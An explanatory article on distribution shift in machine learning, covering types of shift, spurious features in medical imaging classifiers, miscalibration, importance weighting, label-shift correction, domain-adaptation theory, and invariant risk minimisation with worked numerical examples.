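# Distribution shift in machine learning: generalising correctly, detecting novelty and acting cautiously

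## What distribution shift is and why learned models fail under it

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to label paintings of them. Shift also occurs when a hospital uses a diagnostic model trained on images from different scanners. People usually cope with such changes, but learned models often make more errors, and the confidence they report may stay the same.

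Statisticians have long studied distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

### Risk, and the guarantee that training gives

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for the correct answer, or label. The training distribution, p0, fixes how often each pair of x and y turns up in the data the model learns from. The test distribution, p*, does the same for the data it meets in use. (Developers also speak of a "test set", usually meaning examples they held back from the training data. Those come from p0, so the name can mislead.)

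The risk of a model f on a distribution p is its expected loss there:

R(f, p) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p.

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate. Developers don't have the whole distribution, so they choose the model with the lowest average loss on a sample of training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or plain training. With enough examples, the average loss on the sample comes close to the risk on p0, and developers can check this on the held-back examples.

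That is the whole guarantee, and it concerns p0 alone. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes what is left over as an extra term:

R(f, p*) = R(f, p0) + Δ(f).

Δ is zero when the two distributions match, but the classical theory puts no limit on it when they differ. Amodei and colleagues call this an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which most systems need to perform well only when the two distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rare in practice.

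Δ can grow while the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of day images and 30% of night images. If 90% of the training distribution is day images, its risk there is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If it is then used with a camera that records as many night images as day images, its risk rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, even though its error rate on each kind of image is unchanged. This increase can't be predicted from the training risk alone, because a classifier that errs on 7.5% of both kinds would have the same training risk but would stay at 7.5% with the new camera.

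In real cases, a drop in performance can have several possible causes. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a re-test of an existing model on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.67, against 0.76 on the original test set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The researchers examined image date, immunisation, age, sex and disease severity as possible reasons for the drop.

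### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution p(x, y) factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). The common names for types of shift depend on which factor stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts on two social media platforms. People write different things on each platform, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. The day-and-night camera is another example, provided that a dog photographed at night is still labelled a dog.

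Label shift means that the frequency of the labels changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, flu causes the same symptoms all year, but far more patients have it in winter. This changes the correct prediction for the same input. Suppose fever with a cough occurs in 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. If 20% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with those symptoms has about a 67% chance of having it. If only 1% have flu, the chance is about 7%. A model trained on winter patients will therefore overestimate the probability of flu in July.

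Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), and p(x|y) may also change. It tends to happen where people define a class relative to something that changes. For example, a house price that counted as expensive thirty years ago may be ordinary today.

A model may also receive an input unlike anything the training distribution produces, such as its first night image after training only on day images. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution (OOD) or novel input.

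According to Zhao, the most common mistake in using these names is to label a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable plausibly is. In practice, different kinds of shift also tend to occur together, as they did in the best-known medical example.

### Spurious features and the pneumonia classifier

A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. In Zhao's toy model, data comes from different environments, each a source with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. A core feature of the input determines the label in every environment, while a spurious feature agrees with the label with a probability that depends on the environment. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in every training environment, a rule that uses only that feature is wrong 5% of the time in training, but 80% of the time in an environment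 where the agreement is 20%. Nothing in plain training penalises this shortcut, and it may well be easier for a network to learn than the core feature.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from two American sources, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They also tested the networks on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. The share of X-rays with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

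The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone, both far below its score on the pooled data. This can happen if the network gives Mount Sinai X-rays higher scores in general, since most of the pneumonia is there. Ranking the X-rays by hospital, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Some of the signal came from a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

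*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that a model's internal features can contain information the model doesn't rely on, so a model that can identify the source hospital may not be using that information to detect disease. The paper cites a pathology model for which a correction cut the AUC for identifying the source hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

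The better evidence in the pneumonia study comes from an experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases and the error ranges of its two scores overlap, so I would not rely on the apparent fall there. The experiment does establish that the large gain on the training hospitals did not carry over to Indiana, and a developer who looked only at held-back data from the training hospitals would have mistaken that gain for progress.

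The study has other limits. Networks trained on data from a single hospital did not do significantly worse on Indiana's data than on their own hospital's. The shift between hospitals also combined several differences. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, its images looked different, and its labels counted a case as positive even when a radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

Later work has found similar shortcuts. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) recounts a 2021 finding by DeGrave and colleagues that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how hospitals acquired their images. Another known shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and so miss patients who haven't been treated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues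 (2026) cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text, the gap was only 0.840 against 0.812, although the way confidence built up inside the model was consistent with a drain shortcut. They inspected five images by eye and found wrong drain labels in three, so these results are suggestive at most.

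### Silent failure

Distribution shift is more dangerous when a model's accuracy falls while its confidence stays high than when the model fails obviously. Amodei and colleagues had seen this themselves in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean speech does very poorly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its wrong answers.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*). A model that is calibrated on p0 can be miscalibrated on p*. When Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted pneumonia across hospitals, the slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Pedersen and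 colleagues found that a model with an AUC of 0.905 for enlarged hearts was still overconfident. For that reason, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, built a large benchmark that tracks both accuracy and calibration as the data shift.

A classifier can look nearly certain about an input that belongs to none of its known classes, partly because of how it calculates confidence. A typical classifier converts its raw scores for the known classes into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages are relative, so an input that belongs to none of the classes still has the full 100% divided among them. If one raw score happens to be much larger than the rest, that class gets close to 100%.

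A system that acts on its predictions will act confidently on a wrong one if nothing signals the error. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical cleaning robot that has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well. It then uses them in an office and does damage, or it comes across an office pet, which it has never encountered before, and tries to wash it with soap. They add that a wrong diagnosis delivered with high confidence never gets flagged for a doctor to inspect, and that safety checks that are themselves learned models can also fail without warning.

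They therefore want a model to perform well often on p* and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can ideally take a conservative action or ask a human. They assume plenty of labelled data in training and little or none in use. A model can meet the second aim without the first. As Zhao points out, a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner makes no mistakes on those images but is useless for them.

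### The two-worlds argument

Could a clever enough learning method secure the first part by itself? It could not, and the proof is short.

Let A be a set of inputs that p0 never produces and p* sometimes does, and let every input have one of two possible labels. Suppose two worlds agree on every label outside A and disagree on every label inside it. Their training data are identical, so the learner returns the same model in both. On any input in A, that model is right in one world and wrong in the other. Zhao states this as a formal proposition. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same argument to bound the error: in at least one of the worlds, the model errs on at least half of A. If 20% of the inputs in use fall in A, the model's overall error rate in that world is at least 10%, and more data from p0 will not lower this bound. Random guessing doesn't help either, because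 the probabilities of error in the two worlds still add up to one on every input in A. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the corresponding point in probability theory, that p(y|x) as defined by the training distribution is arbitrary where that distribution has no mass.

The argument covers only inputs with no counterpart in training, so it does not apply to the 10% of night images in the earlier example, which do carry information about the night. Often one of the two worlds is also clearly implausible, such as a world in which dogs become cats after dark. But ruling that world out requires an assumption that the training data cannot supply.

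Reasonable-sounding assumptions may not be enough to prevent failure, either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem about learners that have no labels from the test distribution. Their error can exceed one half with high probability, even if p(y|x) stays the same and the training and test input distributions are close by a standard measure.

But declining to answer is not a mistake in either world, and detecting that an input lies in A requires no labels. So the second part of the 2016 aim may still be achievable when the first is not.

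### Five views of what to do

Some researchers want developers to state what stays the same between training and use and to correct for what changes, for instance by giving more weight to the kinds of training example that will be common in use. Others would have the model rely only on features whose relation to the label holds across many environments, expecting that relation to hold in the next one too. A third group would broaden the training data so that fewer inputs are new. Supporters of novelty detection would score each input by how much it differs from the training data and have the model abstain, usually by passing the case to a human, when the score crosses a threshold. A fifth group, concerned with agents that act in the world, holds that an unsure agent should take a safe fallback action, such as stopping, or ask a trusted mentor what to do, because some errors are catastrophic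 and irreversible.

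## The view that stated assumptions make correct generalisation possible

An assumption can rule out one of the two worlds. Statisticians therefore begin by stating what stays the same between training and use. If this assumption is true and the training data cover the inputs that occur in use, statisticians can often prove that a corrected estimate is right on p* and work out how much data it needs. Most of their methods also use unlabelled inputs from p*, which usually cost far less than labelled ones.

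### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, multiplying and dividing by p0(x) turns the risk on the test distribution into an average over the training distribution:

R(f, p*) = Σ p*(x) p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ p0(x) p(y|x) × [p*(x)/p0(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

= E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p0 and w(x) = p*(x)/p0(x).

Developers can estimate the last line from labelled training data by counting each example w(x) times, which is called importance weighting. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) credits Shimodaira with proposing in 2000 that developers also train on the weighted loss. The derivation requires p0(x) to be above zero wherever p*(x) is, because otherwise w(x) is undefined.

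In the day-and-night example, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images. With error rates of 5% and 30%, the classifier's weighted risk is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%. This equals its risk with the new camera, calculated without any labels from that camera.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted night images now dominate it. A standard rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as (Σw)²/Σw². The weights average 1 over the training distribution, so in a large sample the effective share of the data is 1/E[w²]. Here E[w²] = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78, so the share is 36%. Ten thousand training images give about as precise an estimate as 3,600 images from the new camera would.

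This loss grows without limit as the distributions separate. If night images make up a share ε of the training data and half of the test data, the effective share of the sample is 4ε(1 − ε), which is about 4% when one training image in a hundred is a night image and 0.4% when one in a thousand is. The same happens with continuous inputs. If the training inputs follow a bell curve and the test inputs follow the same curve shifted by one standard deviation, 37% of the sample remains effective. A shift of two standard deviations leaves 1.8%, and three leaves about 0.01%. If the curves have the same centre but the test variance is twice the training variance, E[w²] is infinite, even though both curves cover the same inputs.

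The problem is worse when inputs have many features. If each of 100 independent features has a mild shift that would alone leave 90% of the sample effective, the shifts together leave less than 0.003% effective.

Developers also have to estimate the weights. They can train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from unlabelled test inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 75% chance of coming from the test distribution, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Lipton and colleagues warn that weights estimated with logistic regression are not guaranteed to be correct. They add that a biased unweighted model may be preferable to an unbiased weighted one with high variance.

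Liu and colleagues note that the exact densities are often intractable for complex data such as images. Some methods then choose weights without using the densities. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a simple model, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. This may help, but the derivation above doesn't cover it.

### Correcting for label shift

Lipton and colleagues illustrate label shift with a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. They ask what the true rate is and how to correct the classifier without labels for the January X-rays.

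The flu clinic from the previous section shows how the correction works. A classifier that flags every patient with both fever and a cough has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of people with flu whom it flags) and a false-positive rate of 10% (the share of people without flu whom it flags). Under label shift these two rates stay the same whatever the prevalence π, so

share flagged = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π).

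If the classifier flags 38% of patients this week, then π = (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 40%, compared with 20% in the training data. The class weights are 0.4/0.2 = 2 for flu and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for no flu. Developers can retrain with these weights or use them to adjust the predictions. With the adjustment, the predicted chance that a patient with both symptoms has flu rises from 67% to 84%.

The uncorrected share of flags can mislead badly. When only 1% of patients have flu, the classifier still flags 10.7%.

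With k classes, the single equation becomes a system. Lipton and colleagues tabulate how often the classifier predicts class i when the truth is class j, which gives a confusion matrix C. If μ lists how often the classifier predicts each class on the test inputs, then μ = Cw and the class weights are w = C⁻¹μ. They need three assumptions:

- p(x|y) stays the same.
- Every class that occurs in use also occurs in training.
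- C is invertible.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also gives invertibility as the condition for the confusion matrix to determine the weights. With two classes, this means the sensitivity must differ from the false-positive rate, because otherwise the share flagged would be the same at every prevalence.

The method converges on the right weights as data accumulate, even if the classifier is inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated. The error bound doesn't depend on how many pixels an image has, which is a large advantage over weighting by p*(x)/p0(x). But a poor classifier amplifies sampling noise. In the flu example, the calculation divides any error in the share flagged by 0.70. If the sensitivity were 30% and the false-positive rate 20%, it would divide by 0.10, so an error of one point in the share flagged would become an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence.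 Even with the good classifier, the July estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 patients and a true prevalence of 1%, its standard error is about 1.4 points, and it can come out negative. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

Their assumptions also provide a simple test for shift, because they imply that the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the classifier's predictions have. In one experiment, they removed half of the fives from a training set of handwritten digits. Comparing predictions detected the difference more reliably than a leading test that compared the images themselves. After submitting the paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966 to compare screening tests.

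### Models specified in full and in part

A different kind of assumption concerns the relation between x and y itself. A family of models is well specified if it contains the true relation. The same member of the family is then the best predictor for every distribution of inputs, and no weights are necessary. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute to Shimodaira the result that ordinary maximum likelihood is then asymptotically optimal. (Maximum likelihood picks the model under which the observed labels are most probable.)

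Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, which predicts 2.83 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Someone who knows that the relation is quadratic can recover it from three exact observations and predict 9. Weighting the training examples can only change where in the training range the straight line makes its errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe this as the setting where weighting has well-known benefits, because it can shift a model's unavoidable errors to where few test inputs fall.

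Such a family is hard to find. Data can easily single out one relation from a small family, but the true relation may well not be in it. A large neural network can represent almost any relation, including many that fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, so the two-worlds argument applies again.

Partially specified models avoid some of this by assuming less. Take a regression y = βx + v, where v is noise and the only assumption about it is E[v|x] = 0. The noise may have any shape, and its spread may depend on x. For any slope b,

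E[(y − bx)²] = (β − b)² E[x²] + E[v²],

because the cross term 2(β − b)E[xv] is zero. The right-hand side is smallest at b = β whatever the distribution of x. A slope learned on p0 therefore remains the best one on every p* that satisfies the assumption. To estimate it, note that E[x(y − βx)] = 0, so β = E[xy]/E[x²], and replace both expectations with sample averages. Solving equations between averages in this way is the method of moments.

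Sometimes E[v|x] = 0 is false because a hidden cause affects both x and y. Suppose keen employees attend a course more often and would earn more anyway. The earnings gap between attenders and others then overstates the effect of the course, and will mislead an employer who makes the course compulsory. A lottery for free places provides an instrumental variable z, which changes x and is otherwise unrelated to y. The assumption is now E[v|z] = 0, which gives β = cov(z, y)/cov(z, x). If winning a place raises attendance by 40 percentage points and average earnings by £400, the course raises earnings by £400/0.4 = £1,000 for each person who attends because of the lottery. The economist still has to argue that winning affects earnings only through the course, since attendance and earnings records alone don't establish it.

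### Estimating risk without labels

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, brought this econometric approach to machine learning. They sought to estimate how often a model is wrong on p* from unlabelled data alone, a more modest task than making it correct there. The test distribution may look nothing like the training distribution.

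Their method relies on agreement between independent sources. Suppose three classifiers for a two-class problem make errors that are independent given the true label, and each classifier is equally accurate on both classes. Let aᵢ be the probability that classifier i is right, and let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. Classifiers i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate is cᵢcⱼ.

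Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and the first classifier is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Two classifiers would not be enough, because a single agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 98% and 75%.

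Steinhardt and Liang trace this idea to Dawid and Skene (1979) and extend it to losses that depend on a model's predicted probabilities. They assume that the input splits into three views that are independent given the label, and that the loss is the sum of one term per view and a term that doesn't involve the label. Averages of products of the three views' terms then determine the loss within each class, and hence the risk. The number of unlabelled examples required grows with the number of classes but not with the number of parameters.

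The agreement rates still leave one ambiguity, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the same rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of the digits 0 and 1 swapping meanings, which no amount of unlabelled data could reveal. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the model's predictions still match the correct classes on average.

Dependence between the views is a greater danger. Three classifiers that always make the same mistakes agree on every input, so the calculation would put their error at zero even if they were right only 70% of the time. A new scanner could have this effect if it caused all three to make the same mistakes. Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that the three-view assumption is the most restrictive part of their framework. They partly relax it by letting the views depend on a subclass, such as one of several ways to write a 4.

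They built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and then changed the brightness of the test images by varying amounts. The risk estimates stayed accurate throughout. A model retrained using the method did worse than the original under mild changes but much better under large ones. Because they constructed the images to satisfy the three-view assumption, the experiment tests the algorithm but doesn't show how often real data satisfy that assumption. A simpler way to estimate accuracy is from the model's confidence, but the model must stay calibrated under the shift.

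### Whether anyone can check the assumption

Critics object that the covariate shift assumption cannot be tested without labels from p*. Steinhardt and Liang point out that unlabelled inputs carry no information about p*(y|x), so the assumption is compatible with any input distribution. A developer who wrongly makes the assumption therefore gets no warning from the inputs.

The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimates drawn from the same data. In the clinic, the share of patients with fever and a cough rose from 24% to 38%, and both label shift and covariate shift fit the unlabelled data exactly. Under label shift, 40% of patients now have flu, and a patient with both symptoms has an 84% chance of having it. Under covariate shift, 29% of patients have flu, and the chance for a patient with both symptoms stays at 67%.

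Defenders reply that knowing what causes what can often help researchers choose between the two assumptions. Lipton and colleagues cite an argument by Schölkopf and others that covariate shift suits problems where the model predicts an effect from its causes, and label shift suits those where it predicts a cause from its effects. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. But if something unobserved influences both x and y, neither assumption holds exactly.

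Label shift is also partly testable when the inputs are richer than a single yes-or-no symptom. Developers can estimate the class weights, apply them to the training inputs and compare the result with the test inputs. A clear mismatch refutes the assumption, but the assumption can still be false when the two match, as the swapped digits show.

The most direct answer is to obtain a few labels. Laboratory tests on 100 randomly chosen patients with both symptoms would give their flu rate with a standard error below five percentage points, enough to tell 67% from 84% in most cases. Researchers can also use the labels to check afterwards whether p(y|x) was stable. Labelling doesn't help a system that has to be right on the first day, or one whose errors nobody discovers until much later.

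### The domain-adaptation bound and the impossibility results

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution should perform well on another. The best-known answer from this line of work is an upper bound that doesn't assume covariate shift. Let f and g be classifiers from the same family, and let D be the largest difference, over all pairs in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on p* and how often it disagrees on p0. Then

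R(f, p*) ≤ P*(f ≠ g) + R(g, p*)

≤ P0(f ≠ g) + D + R(g, p*)

≤ R(f, p0) + D + [R(g, p0) + R(g, p*)].

The first step holds because f can be wrong only where it disagrees with g or where g is wrong too. The second uses the definition of D, and the third holds because at least one of f and g is wrong wherever they disagree. If we choose g to make the bracket as small as possible and call the result λ, the extra risk Δ(f), which classical theory does not bound, is at most D + λ.

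Unlabelled data are enough to estimate D. But λ depends on test labels, and it is small only if a single classifier in the family does well on both distributions. The bound can also be very loose. A flexible family contains pairs of classifiers that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, so D is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for the two cameras. The bound on the risk is then at least 47.5%, while the true risk is 17.5%. Importance weighting gave the exact answer because it used a stronger assumption.

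Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the other conditions are still needed under covariate shift. No learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs is guaranteed to succeed unless the training and test input distributions are similar and some classifier in the family has low error on both. They also proved that weighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the learner's data are the same in both.

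Suppose a very simple model must give every input the same label. In training, 60% of inputs are of type A with the label "yes" and 40% are of type B with the label "no". In use, 10% are of type B and 90% are of a new type C. Plain training produces a model that always answers "yes". Weighting gives type A a weight of zero, because it no longer occurs, and so produces a model that always answers "no". This cuts the error from 100% to 0% if type C is always "no", but raises it from 10% to 90% if type C is always "yes". In both cases, the relation of label to input is the same in training and use.

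A statistician can fairly answer that this breaks the condition that p0 covers p*. With real data, though, that condition may hold formally and still be of little use. If there are billions of possible inputs and ten thousand training examples, hardly any test input appears in the training data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also found settings where most of that data can be unlabelled test inputs and only the usual number of labelled examples is needed, so collecting unlabelled data from where the model will be used can provably help.

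### Why weights fade in large networks

Another objection is that class weights can lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images the networks called dogs. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, against 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out randomness. The result also held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels.

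Importance weights have less effect on large networks, which can classify every training example correctly and so don't have to trade errors on one example against errors on another. The usual loss, cross-entropy, weakens the effect further. For a correctly classified example it shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the next highest. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives we^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)), which is the same as subtracting log w from the margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only 5.5. As training continues the margins grow without limit, and this fixed amount becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

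Wang and colleagues replied that the problem is the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail with one that falls as 1/m^α, where m is the margin. Weighting an example then has the same effect as dividing its margin by a constant, which still matters however large the margins become. Their loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. For α = 1, however, their theory implies that the usual weights should be cubed, so the original proof no longer determines which weights are right.

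Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, reached a similar conclusion about retraining only the last layer of a network. In their simplified model, the weight that equalises the error of two classes depends on δ, the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With δ = 0.2, the correct weight is 7, and once δ reaches 0.4 no finite weight equalises the errors. Byrd and Lipton had suggested discarding examples of the common class instead of weighting, but Stromberg and colleagues found that their weights give lower error, especially when data are limited.

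Stopping early is another remedy. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183, whereas with weights it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their mathematical model, both methods end at the same solution, so weighting helps only by learning the rare classes sooner. Developers may often stop in time already. Byrd and Lipton report that the language model BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes, while the effect of extreme weights took over 100 to settle. But Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

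These results concern weights in the training loss. A developer can still use weights to estimate the risk of a finished model. A developer who knows the new class frequencies can also adjust a trained classifier's probabilities directly, as in the flu example, provided those probabilities were already calibrated.

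## The view that models should rely on what holds across environments

The corrections in the previous section need data from the test distribution, usually unlabelled inputs. A developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has no such data. But training data often come from several hospitals, countries or years, and the differences between these environments are clues to what may change next. Supporters of this view keep the environments separate and build models on the relations that hold in all of them.

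*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert, so a network can learn to classify the background and then fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cow photographs from one country show pasture and 90% from another, the difference is evidence that the background is unreliable. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which destroys this evidence. Splitting the shuffled dataset at random doesn't restore it, because both halves follow the same distribution.

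### Why causes keep predicting

Suppose exposure to a pollutant (x₁) worsens a lung disease (y), and the disease causes coughing (x₂). Severity y equals x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and coughing x₂ equals y plus noise. At one clinic, exposure and the noise in coughing both have variance 1. At another, exposure has variance 3 and the noise in coughing has variance 4, perhaps because some patients take cough medicine. The best linear prediction of severity from both variables is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the first clinic and 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ at the second. The best linear prediction from exposure alone is x₁ at both clinics.

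If a third clinic gives every patient a medicine that stops the cough, x₂ is always zero. The first clinic's rule then predicts 0.5x₁, half the true average severity, while the exposure rule is still right on average.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves that, in general, the distribution of y given all its direct causes stays the same when an intervention changes any other variable. One equation gives y as a function of its direct causes and some noise, and intervening on another variable replaces only that variable's equation. The proof assumes that nothing intervenes on y itself and that the noise is independent of the causes. The second assumption may be false if a hidden variable affects both the noise and the causes.

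Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this result in reverse to find the causes. It takes every subset of the variables, predicts y from that subset in each environment, and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors match. It discards the subsets that fail and reports only the variables that all the remaining subsets share. At the two clinics, only the subset containing just exposure passes. Coughing alone fails because its coefficient is 0.67 at one clinic and 0.5 at the other, and the empty subset fails because severity has variance 2 at one and 4 at the other.

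The full set of direct causes passes the test with a high probability that the researcher chooses, and whenever it passes, every variable the method reports is a direct cause. The method reports no causes when the environments are too alike to identify any. If the two clinics were identical, for example, every subset would pass, including the empty one, so the method would report no causes.

Relying only on causes can make predictions less accurate. At the first clinic, the mean squared error is 1 from exposure alone but 0.5 from exposure and coughing together, so a model that will be used only at that clinic should use both. Searching for the causes can also take a lot of computation, since 20 variables have over a million subsets. The search also requires variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out individual pixels.

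### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a network to find suitable features for itself. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the model into Φ, which turns an input into features, and w, a classifier that turns the features into a prediction. Write Rₑ for the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ for applying Φ and then w. IRM aims to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

provided that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

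Minimising the sum alone is ordinary training with equal weight on each environment. The condition excludes features such as a green background, because the best way to use them differs between environments. The sum is still needed because features that ignore the input can also meet the condition.

Checking the condition exactly means solving one training problem inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and fixes w at the number 1:

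minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ × [dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² } over Φ.

The derivative measures whether scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the risk in environment e. It is zero when the predictions have the best scale for that environment. Squaring it penalises predictions that are too strong or too weak. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and at λ = 0 only plain training remains.

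### Coloured MNIST

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues made a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a known spurious feature. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature is colour, which they added by making each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

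A rule that uses only colour is right on 85% of the pooled training data, while a rule that uses only shape is right on 75%. Plain training therefore favours the colour rule, but that rule is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

The penalty can discourage a model from using colour without discouraging it from using shape. Suppose label, colour and shape are each coded as +1 or −1, the model outputs a times the colour, and the loss is half the squared error. The derivative is then a² − 0.6a in the first training environment and a² − 0.8a in the second. The best a is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so both derivatives are zero only when a = 0, which means the model ignores the colour. If the model uses shape instead, the derivative is a² − 0.5a in both environments, and a = 0.5 makes both zero.

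In the experiment, plain training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

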